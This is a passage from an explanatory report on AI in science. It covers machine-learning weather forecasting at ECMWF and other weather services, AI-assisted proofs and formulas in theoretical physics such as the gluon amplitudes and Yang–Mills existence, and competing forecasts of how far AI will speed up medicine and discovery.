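3. The training program compares the prediction with ERA5 and adjusts GraphCast's 36.7 million internal parameters to make the error smaller.
4. Later in training, GraphCast has to predict up to 12 steps (three days) in a row, using its own output as the next input.

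Training took about four weeks on 32 of Google's AI chips. The trained model makes a ten-day forecast in 40 steps, taking less than a minute on one chip.

GraphCast gives a single forecast. Its successor GenCast, introduced a year later (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023, *GenCast*), produces an ensemble. GenCast starts each 12-hour step with random noise and refines it repeatedly, guided by the two previous weather states, until it looks like real weather. Each run uses different noise, so running the model 50 times gives 50 different forecasts.

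### How to score a forecast

The usual score for a single forecast is the root mean square error (RMSE):

RMSE = √(average of (forecast − actual)²)

The average covers many dates and every point on the globe, weighted by area. A lower RMSE is better, but a vague forecast can score better than a specific one. Suppose a storm with 20 m/s winds is equally likely to hit either of two towns and leave the other calm. A forecast of 20 m/s in one town and calm in the other is exactly right half the time and wrong by 20 m/s in both towns the other half, for an RMSE of about 14 m/s. A forecast of 10 m/s in both towns is always wrong by 10 m/s, so its RMSE is only 10 m/s, although neither town will have that weather. GraphCast was trained to minimise squared error, and its forecasts become blurrier the further ahead they look.

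To check that blurring didn't explain GraphCast's lead, Lam and colleagues also blurred ECMWF's forecasts by the amount that most improved their scores. GraphCast still scored better on 88% of measures, down from 90%.

Ensembles need a different score, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). It is the average distance between the forecasts and the actual value, minus half the average distance between two randomly chosen forecasts. If half an ensemble predicts 16°C, half predicts 24°C and the temperature turns out to be 24°C, the score is 4 − 2 = 2. A single forecast of 20°C would score 4, which is worse, so CRPS doesn't reward replacing an ensemble's forecasts with their average.

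WeatherBench is the standard benchmark for AI weather models. Rasp, Dueben and colleagues (2020) created it because early researchers used different data and scores, which made their results hard to compare. The 2023 version covers forecasts 1 to 14 days ahead. Its main scores are for temperature, wind, humidity, pressure and rain, and it follows the procedures weather centres already use to check their own forecasts. Three of its authors worked at ECMWF.

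WeatherBench has two flaws that matter for real forecasting. It averages everything onto a grid with points about 170 km apart at the equator, which hides local detail. Most AI models in the benchmark also start from ERA5, which can include observations made up to nine hours after the forecast's official start, while a live forecast has about three hours of such observations. This difference changed GraphCast's errors by up to 5%.

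### From papers to daily forecasts

The dates below come from the research papers, ECMWF's announcements, and slides on the history of AI forecasting published by MeteoSwiss, the Swiss weather service.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Researchers publish early attempts at global forecasting with machine learning |
| February 2020 | WeatherBench appears |
| February 2022 | Ryan Keisler's model comes close to some weather services' models |
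| November 2022 | Huawei's Pangu-Weather beats ECMWF's main single forecast on standard scores |
| December 2022 | GraphCast beats it on 90% of 1,380 measures |
| October 2023 | ECMWF releases experimental forecasts from its own model, AIFS |
| December 2023 | GenCast beats ECMWF's ensemble on 97% of 1,320 measures |
| February 2025 | AIFS becomes operational, with round-the-clock support |
| July 2025 | An ensemble version of AIFS becomes operational |
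| May 2026 | ECMWF releases version 2 of both |

The lag from Pangu-Weather to the first operational AIFS was 27 months.

The benchmark lead carried over to live forecasts. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025*, ECMWF's yearly review, that AIFS's errors several days ahead are typically 5–15% smaller than the physics model's. For rain, the gain is about 10%, which makes a forecast as accurate as one issued half a day to a day later used to be. By comparison, a 2024 upgrade to the physics model improved scores by several percent, the largest gain for the upper-air ensemble from a single upgrade since 2011.

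The AI ensemble runs more than ten times faster than the physics-based system and uses about a thousandth of the energy, according to ECMWF (2025). Part of this saving comes from the AI system's coarser grid, with points 31 km apart instead of 9 km. As a rule of thumb, the computing a physics model needs is inversely proportional to the cube of its grid spacing, so going from 9 km to 31 km would by itself cut it by a factor of about 40. The energy figure excludes training the AI model.

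Forecasts have limited room to improve further. Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues cite estimates that useful forecasts now reach about 10 days ahead and could reach about 15 at most. Half of that five-day gain would have to come from better estimates of the weather at the start of the forecast, so a better model alone might add two and a half days.

Beyond that range, forecasts can only show how the odds differ from normal. On 4 December 2026, ECMWF announced experimental AI forecasts up to six weeks ahead, which match the skill of its physics-based ensemble from week two onwards (Snell (2026), in *AIFS-SUBS*).

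### Other weather services in 2026

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) put three AI-based systems into operation in December 2025. It built the first by fine-tuning a Google DeepMind model (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025, *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications*). According to TechSpot, a 16-day forecast from the fine-tuned model takes 0.3% as much computing as one from NOAA's physics model.

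NOAA's AI ensemble stays accurate 18 to 24 hours further ahead than its older ensemble. But the best of NOAA's three systems combines 31 AI forecasts with 31 physics-based ones. In early tests, this combination consistently beat either set alone (ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026)).

The German and Canadian weather services also issue real-time AI forecasts. Britain's Met Office has moved more slowly. Its FastNet model now matches its physics model on measures such as root-mean-square error, but *Model Card for FastNet-global*, from the Met Office and the Alan Turing Institute, still calls the public release experimental.

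Smaller weather services may be able to produce AI forecasts without a supercomputer. In November 2026, ECMWF was piloting software that lets public institutions run these forecasts on desktop-like machines, according to *Forecast-in-a-Box* (Remete, 2026). Smaller services would still need a starting analysis from a larger centre.

### Why adoption was so quick

The most important reason was probably fast feedback. Anyone can check a ten-day forecast ten days later, and two forecasts a day give 730 global tests a year. Breast cancer screening also had large archives of past cases and software that could run beside the existing method, but the MASAI trial took almost five years to report its interval cancers.

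The training data, ERA5, already existed too. ECMWF had released it for other purposes, much as biologists had built the Protein Data Bank long before AlphaFold. Several companies published their models, so from 2023 ECMWF could run GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and others every day on live data and post the results. Meteorologists could compare these forecasts with the physics model's for months while continuing to use the physics model.

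Few institutions had to agree before ECMWF could run AIFS, whereas a new medical treatment may need the agreement of a drug regulator, insurers and thousands of separate hospitals. The forecasts reached the national weather services of ECMWF's 35 member and cooperating countries through existing channels. Testing them required no trials on people, because they could be compared with the actual weather.

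The decision was also easier because ECMWF was adding an AI model alongside its physics model. It still runs both, and forecasters choose which to use. A centre that wanted to switch off its physics model would need much stronger evidence.

### What a better forecast is worth

A forecast helps only if it changes what somebody does. In a simple model used by Price and colleagues, preparing for a heatwave costs C and being unprepared when one hits costs L, so preparing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a heatwave exceeds C/L. If relief supplies cost a twentieth of the harm they prevent, a city should act whenever the forecast chance exceeds 5%.

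In this example, GenCast's forecasts of extreme heat a day ahead had 1.9 times the value of ECMWF's, on a scale where 0 means no better than knowing the usual climate and 1 means perfect. These are potential values, because they assume that the city always acts on the odds and that its supplies reach people in time.

The evidence on deaths covers weather forecasts in general rather than AI forecasts specifically. In *Fatal Errors* (2023), Shrader, Bakkensen and Lemoine compared US deaths with temperature forecasts over 12 years. More people died when the forecast was too mild, but forecasts that were too extreme didn't reduce deaths. They estimate that making forecasts 50% more accurate would save 2,200 lives a year.

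AI's effect on US deaths is probably much smaller so far. AI typically improves forecasts several days ahead by 5–15%, but Shrader and colleagues studied next-day forecasts. GraphCast had almost no advantage in forecasting surface temperature 12 hours ahead. GenCast did better at short range, so newer models may help more.

Warnings can save lives when a city acts on them. Philadelphia began a heat warning system in 1995 that included home visits and a telephone helpline. Kristie Ebi and colleagues later compared deaths among older people on dangerously hot days with and without a warning, and estimated that the system had saved 117 lives in three years, though with considerable uncertainty. The forecasts came from conventional models. The study can't separate the effect of the forecasts from that of the visits and phone calls.

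*The value of forecasts* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in the Indian state of Telangana that tested a forecast by itself. Farmers there depend on the monsoon for 80% of their rain, and its start date varies widely. The trial randomly assigned 250 villages to receive a forecast of the start date, an offer of insurance or neither. The forecast came about 40 days ahead from a German institute, not from an AI model like GraphCast.

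Farmers who learned from the forecast that the monsoon would come later than they had expected planted less land, while those who got good news spent more on seeds, fertiliser and other inputs. Some also changed their crops or their work outside farming. The forecast would have been right in about 73% of the past 50 years, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India*. The average benefit also depends on what farmers lose when the forecast is wrong, so one good season isn't enough to measure it.

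In 2025, India's government sent AI-based monsoon forecasts to about 38 million farmers. Precision Development, a nonprofit that advises farmers by phone, randomly assigned areas of Odisha state to treatment or control groups for a survey. This kind of study can test whether AI forecasts change what farmers do, which accuracy scores don't measure.

### Rare extremes

AI weather models learn from past weather, which includes few examples of the most dangerous events and none that break existing records. In 2025, Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues found that ECMWF's physics model predicted record-breaking heat, cold and wind better than GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and a third AI model. The AI models tended to underestimate how extreme the records would be.

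Another group, led by Y. Qiang Sun, trained Nvidia's FourCastNet on data without any strong tropical cyclones (categories 3 to 5). The model failed to predict category 5 storms, but it did better when its training data included strong storms in a different ocean. AI models can therefore transfer some of what they learn, but they may miss an event unlike any in their training data.

AIFS predicts the positions of tropical cyclones better than the physics model does, but it generally underestimates their strength. A coastal city needs to know both to decide whether to evacuate, so forecasters still have good reason to consult the physics model.

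Average scores can also miss improvements in realism. Version 2 of AIFS produces less blurry forecasts and more realistic vertical air movements, but Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that these changes didn't directly improve its scores.

### Continued dependence on physics

The physics model helped to create the AI models' training data, and it still supplies the starting analysis for AIFS. This dependence caused a problem in 2026, when ECMWF prepared an upgrade that made the analysis more accurate. The first version of AIFS had learned the quirks of the old analysis, so its forecasts got worse when it started from the improved one, with errors in surface temperature rising by up to 20%.

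ECMWF retrained AIFS on data from the upgraded system, which removed most of the problem, and released the retrained model and the upgrade together on 12 May. GraphCast and Microsoft's Aurora had also become less accurate. ECMWF stopped running them in real time, along with Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet, partly because newer models had overtaken them (Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry, 2026, *Farewell to the external AI models*).

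ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a prototype model that learns directly from observations and needs neither ERA5 nor a physics-based analysis. It can produce a forecast within minutes of new observations arriving, but so far it uses data from only some of the available instruments and has to handle missing, late and faulty data. ECMWF says it aims to combine AI with physical modelling, not to replace physical modelling.

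## Theoretical physics: proofs, formulas and new laws of nature

Theoretical physicists can sometimes check a formula or a proof about as quickly as meteorologists can check a forecast, but it may take decades before an experiment can test a proposed law of nature. In 2026, AI models found a formula that experts had failed to find and proved that an important quantum theory is mathematically sound, but by December they had not discovered a new law of nature.

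### Three meanings of "new physics"

"New physics" can mean three things. A new consequence of an accepted theory follows from equations physicists already use, but nobody had worked it out. A new theory changes the equations. A new phenomenon is something that experiments or observations show happening in nature. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, provides an example of each.

| Meaning | Example from general relativity | What AI had delivered by December 2026 |
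|---|---|---|
| New consequence of an accepted theory | Einstein's 1916 calculation that gravity can travel as waves | Several, including the two main cases below |
| New theory | General relativity itself (1915) | None that physicists have adopted |
| New phenomenon | The detection of gravitational waves (2015) | No new particle or force, but some smaller surprises in laboratory data |

### A formula for gluons

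Gluons are the particles that carry the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together. To predict how likely gluons are to scatter in a particular way, physicists calculate a number called a scattering amplitude. The textbook method is to draw every way the particles can interact and add up the contributions. The simplest drawings, known as tree diagrams, number 4 for four gluons, 220 for six and more than 10 million for ten. Yet the total is sometimes very simple. In 1986, Stephen Parke and Tomasz Taylor found a one-line formula for an important family of these amplitudes.

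Each gluon has positive or negative helicity, depending on how its spin lines up with its motion. Standard arguments imply that the tree amplitude is zero when exactly one gluon has negative helicity, but they apply only when the gluons' momenta have no special alignment. Alfredo Guevara, David Skinner and Andrew Strominger suspected that the amplitude was not zero for one such alignment, the half-collinear regime.

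They worked out the amplitudes by hand for up to six gluons, but the results were too complicated to reveal a general rule. An earlier version of ChatGPT didn't help. "It just fumbled," Strominger recalls in Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* He tried again in early 2026 at the invitation of Alex Lupsasca, a former student who had joined OpenAI. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) describes what happened next:

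1. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified the expressions for up to six gluons.
2. It spotted a pattern in the shorter versions and proposed a formula for any number of gluons.
3. An internal version of GPT-5.2 worked on the problem for about 12 hours, reached the same formula and proved it.
4. The physicists checked the result by hand and wrote the paper, which took a week.

The formula covers the case in which one gluon turns into all the others. Leaving out some standard factors, the amplitude for n gluons is a product of n − 2 brackets:

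A = ½(s₂ + t₂) × ½(s₃ + t₃) × … × ½(sₙ₋₁ + tₙ₋₁)

Each s and t is +1 or −1, depending on the gluons' momenta. Every bracket therefore equals 1, 0 or −1, and so does the amplitude. With five gluons, for example, brackets of 1, −1 and 1 give an amplitude of −1, and if any bracket is 0, the amplitude is 0.

The proof was necessary because a pattern that holds in a few cases can fail in the next. If you mark points on a circle and join every pair with a straight line, one to five points divide the circle into at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions, but six points give at most 31, not 32.

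The physicists also confirmed that the formula satisfies the Berends–Giele recursion, a standard method that builds amplitudes for many particles from those for fewer. Another check used the soft theorem, which fixes how an amplitude must behave as one particle's energy approaches zero.

The result reveals little about nature directly. Gluons in ordinary space and time can't have the half-collinear alignment, so no collider could observe this process. The alignment occurs only if the momenta are complex numbers, or in a hypothetical world with two dimensions of time and two of space. Physicists often calculate in such settings because the answers can help them understand real collisions.

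Its value more likely lies in what theorists do with it. Nima Arkani-Hamed of the Institute for Advanced Study, who had been curious about these processes for about 15 years, said simple formulas often lead physicists to deeper structures. By the time OpenAI announced the result, the team had extended it to gravitons, the hypothetical particles that would carry gravity.

Lupsasca called it the first significant discovery in theoretical physics "done by an AI". That gives the AI slightly too much credit, since people chose the problem, suspected the textbooks were wrong and calculated the cases that revealed the pattern. Strominger said his team might have found the trick the next day, or might never have found it.

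### A relation that experts could not prove

Giorgio Parisi, who shared the 2021 Nobel Prize in Physics, had a similar experience with Claude. He and Francesco Zamponi study jamming, which happens when loose objects suddenly lock into a rigid but disordered mass. For example, if you keep adding balls to a box, eventually none of them can move.

In 2014, Parisi, Zamponi and their colleagues noticed that two numbers in their theory, a and b, always seemed to add up to 1. The numbers describe the forces between touching spheres and the gaps between nearby ones. The researchers tried for years to prove that a + b = 1.

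Physics World's *AI model helps physics Nobel laureate out of a decade-old mathematical jam* explains how the physicists finally proved the relation. They first asked Claude to reproduce their old numerical results, and then to find a proof. Its first attempt had the right idea but contained minor mathematical errors, which took several rounds to fix. Zamponi said they had been looking for something complicated, such as a hidden symmetry, and had missed a much simpler argument.

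The proof also connects their theory, which is exact only in infinitely many dimensions, with a more concrete one from a group in Lausanne. The researchers published their whole conversation with Claude, so others can see who contributed what. Like the gluon result, the proof showed a consequence of an existing theory.

### What it means for Yang–Mills theory to exist

OpenAI's next major physics result was much larger. In 1954, Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills proposed the type of theory that now describes electromagnetism and both nuclear forces. Its predictions have passed decades of tests. But physicists make those predictions using approximations and simulations, and nobody had proved that the exact theory makes mathematical sense, according to 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026), a post on a physicist's blog.

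One way to define such a theory is to replace space and time with a grid of points, where every calculation gives a finite answer, and then shrink the spacing towards zero. The answers must approach fixed values as the spacing shrinks. The resulting theory must also obey basic axioms, for example that probabilities are never negative, and its particles must still interact, which is not guaranteed. In 2021, Michael Aizenman and Hugo Duminil-Copin published a proof that in a simpler four-dimensional theory, the interactions vanish as the spacing approaches zero.

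On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced an AI proof that pure Yang–Mills theory exists in four dimensions (three of space and one of time). "Pure" means the theory contains only force-carrying particles such as gluons, without quarks or other matter. KITP's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group* describes the proof as part of a wider claim about the theory of quarks and gluons and about the Standard Model, the accepted theory of all known particles.

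### Why the mass gap is a separate question

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof that Yang–Mills theory exists and has a mass gap. A theory has a mass gap if every state except empty space has at least a certain energy:

E ≥ Δ, where Δ is greater than zero

Light has no such minimum, because a photon with a longer wavelength always has less energy. Gluons have no mass either, but experiments never find one alone. Computer simulations suggest that the lightest particle made only of gluons, called a glueball, would weigh almost twice as much as a proton, but nobody has turned those simulations into a proof.

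Proving that a theory exists doesn't prove that it has a mass gap. The quantum theory of light without matter, for example, is mathematically sound but has no gap. To prove the gap in Yang–Mills theory, mathematicians would have to show, roughly, that the connection between what happens at two points weakens exponentially with the distance between them.

The question relates to where ordinary mass comes from. The masses of the quarks in a proton add up to only about 1% of the proton's mass. Most of the rest comes from the particles' motion and the energy of their interactions (Antipov, 2026, *Теория Янга — Миллса простыми словами*). The question, which carries a $1 million prize, was still open on 1 December.

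### What the committee checked

OpenAI gave its proof to outside experts instead of publishing it immediately. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* described manuscripts like this one as "a form of raw research data" that scientists would have to turn into understanding. David Gross, who won a Nobel Prize for work on the strong force, chaired a committee of five. Another member, Arthur Jaffe, is a major figure in the effort to make such theories mathematically rigorous.

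The proof came in two versions. The written version is 1,147 pages long, according to *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026). The other was in Lean, a programming language for proofs. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that a formal proof is worked out down to the basic rules of logic, which takes so many steps that people generally have a computer check it.

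The computer can't check whether the theorem is the one people care about. Suppose someone defined Yang–Mills theory only as a quantum theory with certain symmetries. A theory whose particles never interact might fit that definition, and Lean would correctly accept a proof that such a theory exists. So in early November, the committee was comparing the proof's definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics.

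Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the theorem OpenAI offered as a test was at first "a bit too weak" to show that the theory was Yang–Mills. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. This settles the existence question for the pure theory.

The committee also concluded that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the proof relies on, which makes it harder to tell how much of the argument was new. Other researchers were using AI on the same problem, including Ethan Sussman and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. According to 4 gravitons, OpenAI's timeline dates its result to before they posted their unfinished work.

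Many researchers objected to the committee's decision to keep the proof private while checking it. The Lean version came out on 10 November. On 25 November, the committee released everything else it had from OpenAI, marked as unassessed. It still thinks a short delay is useful, but wants the physics community to set the rules.

Many other proofs need such checks too. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, about 45% of them with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Three of the papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error.

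Acceptance of a proof can take longer than checking it. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) reaffirms that the institute's prizes depend on both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". Its rules require at least two years to pass after publication before it awards a prize.

The proof will probably change few predictions, since the approximations physicists already use work well. The same applies to a more recent project by the physicist Nathaniel Craig, who used GPT-6 Astra to develop a possible definition of the Standard Model on a grid. This is difficult because the weak force acts only on left-handed particles, and simple grids add unwanted right-handed partners. OpenAI's *A step toward defining the Standard Model on a lattice* presents his solution as a candidate. If the solution holds up, it will make an accepted theory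 more precise.

### What physicists think AI can do

Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, and his colleagues produced the clearest measure of AI's skill at physics calculations. They collected 50 problems that physicists had solved but never published, so no model could have memorised the answers. Each would take a leading expert about a day to solve.

Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that the best models solved about 60% of the problems in September, and that GPT-6 Astra scored almost 90% soon afterwards. When the researchers showed Astra the official answers to the problems it had missed, it pointed out errors in those answers, and they raised its score to 49 out of 50. Astra did about 50 days of expert work for under $150, at less than $3 per correct answer.

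The benchmark was saturated before its release, and Raju doesn't plan a second version. He told Kagan-Kans that AI had "kind of hit the ceiling of well-defined calculations that people can do".

The physicists Kagan-Kans interviewed agreed that AI was changing their work, but they use it in different ways. Juan Maldacena, one of the field's best-known theorists, has it do some calculations and search the literature. Andreas Karch, who wrote one of the wrong answers in Raju's benchmark, keeps AI agents running around the clock. He also has Astra check one of his old papers each day, and it nearly always finds something to comment on. (OpenAI gives him a free subscription.)

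Physicists disagree more about whether AI can choose what to work on. At a meeting covered by Physics World, Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, speaking for himself, disputed Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz's account of AI's progress. Ginsberg argued that asking good questions is still entirely a human skill, and that language models give the consensus answer when physics needs a different one.

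The jamming proof is evidence against his second point, because Claude found an argument that the experts had overlooked. The cases so far fit his first point better, since people posed the gluon and jamming problems, and the Yang–Mills problem had been famous for decades.

Kagan-Kans doubts that physics will follow mathematics, where AI has also solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Many of the biggest questions in physics are too vague to give to an AI as a calculation, and the answers have to agree with experiments.

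### Why a law of nature waits for data

A prediction can be right for decades before anyone can test it. *The Physics Department That Slowed Down* lists waits between prediction and detection of 48 years for the Higgs boson and 99 years for gravitational waves. The Higgs boson is a particle linked to the field that gives many other particles their mass. Gravitational waves are tiny ripples in space and time, produced, for example, when black holes collide.

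| | Higgs boson | Gravitational waves |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 1964 | 1916 |
| Approval of the instrument | 1994 (Large Hadron Collider) | 1990 (LIGO) |
| Start of the main search | 2010 | 2002 |
| First observation | 2012 | 2015 |

In both cases, more than half of the wait passed before anyone approved the instrument. Theorists couldn't predict the Higgs boson's mass, so experimenters had to search a wide range of energies. The collider that found it sits in a 27 km tunnel and needed more than 1,200 large superconducting magnets to bend its beams.

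LIGO had to measure a change in length of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres over 4 km, roughly a four-hundredth of the width of a proton. Its first detectors found nothing between 2002 and 2010. After a five-year upgrade, the new ones picked up a signal almost immediately.

Once an instrument is running, physicists also have to rule out chance. Particle physicists usually claim a discovery only at five sigma, which means that if there were no new particle, random variation would produce a signal at least that strong about once in 3.5 million tries. This is different from the probability that the claim is wrong.

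In a simple counting experiment, the significance is about S/√B, where S is the number of extra events and B is the number expected without a new particle. Suppose a month of data contains 250 extra events on top of an expected 10,000:

250 / √10,000 = 2.5 sigma

Four months at the same rate would produce 1,000 extra events on top of 40,000, a significance of five sigma. Doubling the significance therefore takes four times as much data.

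The standard is strict because physicists search in so many places. A three-sigma excess occurs by chance about once in 740 tries, and physicists may examine hundreds of energies and types of collision in a collider experiment. In December 2015, two experiments at the Large Hadron Collider recorded more pairs of photons than expected at one energy. Theorists wrote about 500 papers to explain the excess, but it disappeared in the following year's data. AI could have produced those papers faster, but physicists would still have needed the new data to settle the question.

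Five sigma doesn't protect against faulty equipment either. In 2011, the OPERA experiment reported at about six sigma that particles called neutrinos had travelled faster than light. The result was wrong, partly because of a loose fibre-optic cable. Physicists therefore also want a second experiment to confirm a surprising result.

### When the data already exist

Some new theories can be tested right away against existing data. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. In November 1915, Einstein calculated the extra shift from general relativity and got the right answer, 43 arcseconds (about a hundredth of a degree) per century.

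Existing data can also rule theories out. In 2017, gravitational waves and gamma rays from the same collision of two neutron stars reached Earth within two seconds of each other, after travelling for about 130 million years. They must therefore move at almost exactly the same speed, which ruled out many alternatives to general relativity. Physicists could apply this test to an AI system's new theory of gravity on the day it was proposed.

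Archives may also contain unknown phenomena. In 2007, Duncan Lorimer and colleagues searched recordings from 2001 and discovered the first fast radio burst, a brief, powerful flash from far outside our galaxy. A neural network later found 72 more bursts, from another source, in recordings that researchers had already searched.

AI can find unexpected patterns in new laboratory data too. In 2025, Wentao Yu, Ilya Nemenman, Justin Burton and colleagues at Emory University trained a neural network on the movements of dust particles in an electrically charged gas. The network accurately learned the forces between the particles, and the results contradicted some common assumptions, including that a particle's charge is proportional to its size. This is new physics in a modest sense, since the forces still come from ordinary electromagnetism.

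However, an archive contains only what somebody chose to record. During the search for the Higgs boson, computers at the Large Hadron Collider kept only the tiny fraction of collisions they were programmed to select. A new particle that appeared only in the discarded collisions would have left no data to search.

AI may also improve the instruments. Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari used an algorithm to design gravitational-wave detectors, some of which outperformed the best human designs in simulations. These detectors would still have to be built, and improving an existing one is quicker. In 2025, researchers reported that an AI controller had greatly reduced the noise from one of LIGO's mirror-control systems. Such tools could shorten the wait for data even if AI never proposes a successful theory.

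### Hassabis's test

Demis Hassabis has proposed a test of whether AI could produce a new theory. Developers would train a model only on knowledge available up to about 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

This would be much harder than deriving a formula from accepted equations, because the model would have to replace Newton's theory of gravity. Physicists could easily mark the result by checking whether the model's equations gave the right shift for Mercury's orbit and predicted how much the Sun bends starlight, which astronomers first measured in 1919.

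If the model passed, and no later knowledge had leaked into its training data, that would be strong evidence that AI can create a fundamental theory. Keeping later knowledge out would be hard, because a scanned book may have the wrong date or a modern introduction.

Passing would show less about whether AI can choose a good problem. By 1911, Einstein had already published the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, and mathematicians had developed the geometry he would need. Asking for a theory of gravity compatible with special relativity, Einstein's earlier theory of space and time, would give the AI even more help.

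The number of attempts matters too. If the model proposed 1,000 theories and one was general relativity, today's physicists could pick it out because they know the answer. Physicists in 1911 would have had to test the candidates against each other, and physicists in 2026 would face the same problem with a new theory.

Physicists might also have no observation comparable to Mercury's orbit to test a new theory against. Many theorists want a theory that combines gravity with quantum mechanics, but its clearest effects may appear only at energies about 10¹⁵ times higher than those of the Large Hadron Collider. Even if a model that passed Hassabis's test proposed the right theory, physicists might therefore be unable to confirm it.

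A failure would be hard to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1911 than developers use to train today's best models, so a model might fail because it was trained on too little text to reason well about anything.

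## Forecasts of when AI will cure diseases and make discoveries

Forecasts of what AI will do for medicine differ by decades. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expects that once AI is powerful enough, biology will make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. A panel of several hundred experts expects much smaller gains in health by the end of the century, even if AI advances rapidly. In mathematics, AI has already reached some of the forecast milestones, earlier than predicted.

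### Amodei's compressed century

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) counts its 5 to 10 years from the arrival of "powerful AI", a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It could work alone on a task for weeks and direct people or robots in a laboratory. Millions of copies could run at once, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Amodei thought it could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he wrote that it could be as little as one or two years away. If it arrives in 2027, the 5 to 10 years would end between 2032 and 2037.

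His argument starts from the observation that a few discoveries drive most of biology. He counts about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and guesses that together they account for more than half of all progress. He thinks AI could make them at least ten times as often, for three reasons:

- The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill limits the rate more than luck or slow experiments do.
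- Many could have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.
- Most don't depend on each other, so AI could work on many at the same time.

Amodei doubts that AI could speed biology up a hundredfold, because experiments take time and some can't start until others finish. He lists five things that limit what intelligence can achieve.

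| Limit | Amodei's example |
|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals develop at a fixed speed |
| Lack of data | Physicists have many theories but too little collider data to choose between them |
| Complexity | Even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead |
| Human constraints | Legal requirements for clinical trials, and people's reluctance to change their habits |
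| Laws of physics | Nothing travels faster than light |

He expects AI to find ways around some of these limits over time, for example by developing cell experiments that replace animal tests.

The weakest step in his argument is the claim that everything else in biology and medicine "mostly follows" from the big discoveries. The rest does follow, but slowly. In 2012, researchers showed that CRISPR could cut chosen DNA, and regulators approved the first treatment based on it in late 2023. Karikó and Weissman's work on mRNA came 15 years before the first mRNA vaccines. If AI made ten such discoveries next year, patients might still wait a decade for most of the treatments.

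Some of Amodei's predictions also go beyond a century of progress at the current pace. He notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, and says AI could make reductions of 95% or more possible. At 2% a year, death rates would fall by 87% in 100 years, and a 95% reduction would take almost 150 years. Part of the decline also came from people giving up smoking, which faster laboratory research can't reproduce.

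He also suggests that human lifespan could double to 150 years, since life expectancy almost doubled in the 20th century. But much of that increase came from preventing childhood deaths, as he acknowledges. Now that few children die in rich countries, doubling life expectancy again would require slowing ageing, which no treatment has yet been shown to do in people. Amodei calls his predictions guesses and expects many details to be wrong.

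### Reasons to expect slower progress

*Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), a reply on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, agrees with much of Amodei's essay but expects slower progress, because human imperfections and institutional and legal constraints will hold AI back more than he thinks. Teslo makes a similar argument about clinical trials.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Medical AI isn’t the bottleneck to medical progress*, argue that the main obstacle is a world economy too small to support the infrastructure that transformative medicine would need, rather than medical research. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work of all kinds, so the argument suits their business. But it fits the history of tuberculosis, which doctors have been able to cure for decades but still kills more than a million people a year, mostly in poorer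 countries.

The history of drug development also gives reason for caution. OpenAI says the cost of developing drugs has roughly doubled every nine years. Meanwhile, the cost of reading a genome fell by several orders of magnitude, so a huge improvement in one of biology's main tools didn't make drug development cheaper.

Amodei would answer that earlier tools only produced or analysed data, while powerful AI would do nearly everything a biologist does, including choosing and directing experiments. If he is right, the history of earlier tools is a poor guide. But AI would still need people to take part in trials, and drug companies' plans are modest so far. Survey data in Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* (2026) suggest that the number of new drug development programmes could grow by more than 10% in three to five years.

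### How Epoch AI extends benchmark trends

Amodei bases his forecast on what a future system could do. *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned from Epoch AI, starts from existing test scores and assumes recent trends will continue.

For each benchmark, Epoch AI kept only the scores of models that were the best available when they came out. It rescaled the scores so that 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect, then fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

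score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here t is the date, t₀ is the date when the score reaches one half, and k sets how steeply the curve rises. On this curve, the ratio of right to wrong answers grows by the same factor every year. If the best score rises from 20% to 50% in a year, the ratio goes from 1:4 to 1:1, a fourfold increase. The curve then predicts 4:1 (80%) a year later and 16:1 (94%) the year after that.

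On this basis, Epoch AI expected models to solve PoseBusters within a few years and an open-ended version of ProtocolQA by 2030. It thought they could solve FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, as early as 2027.

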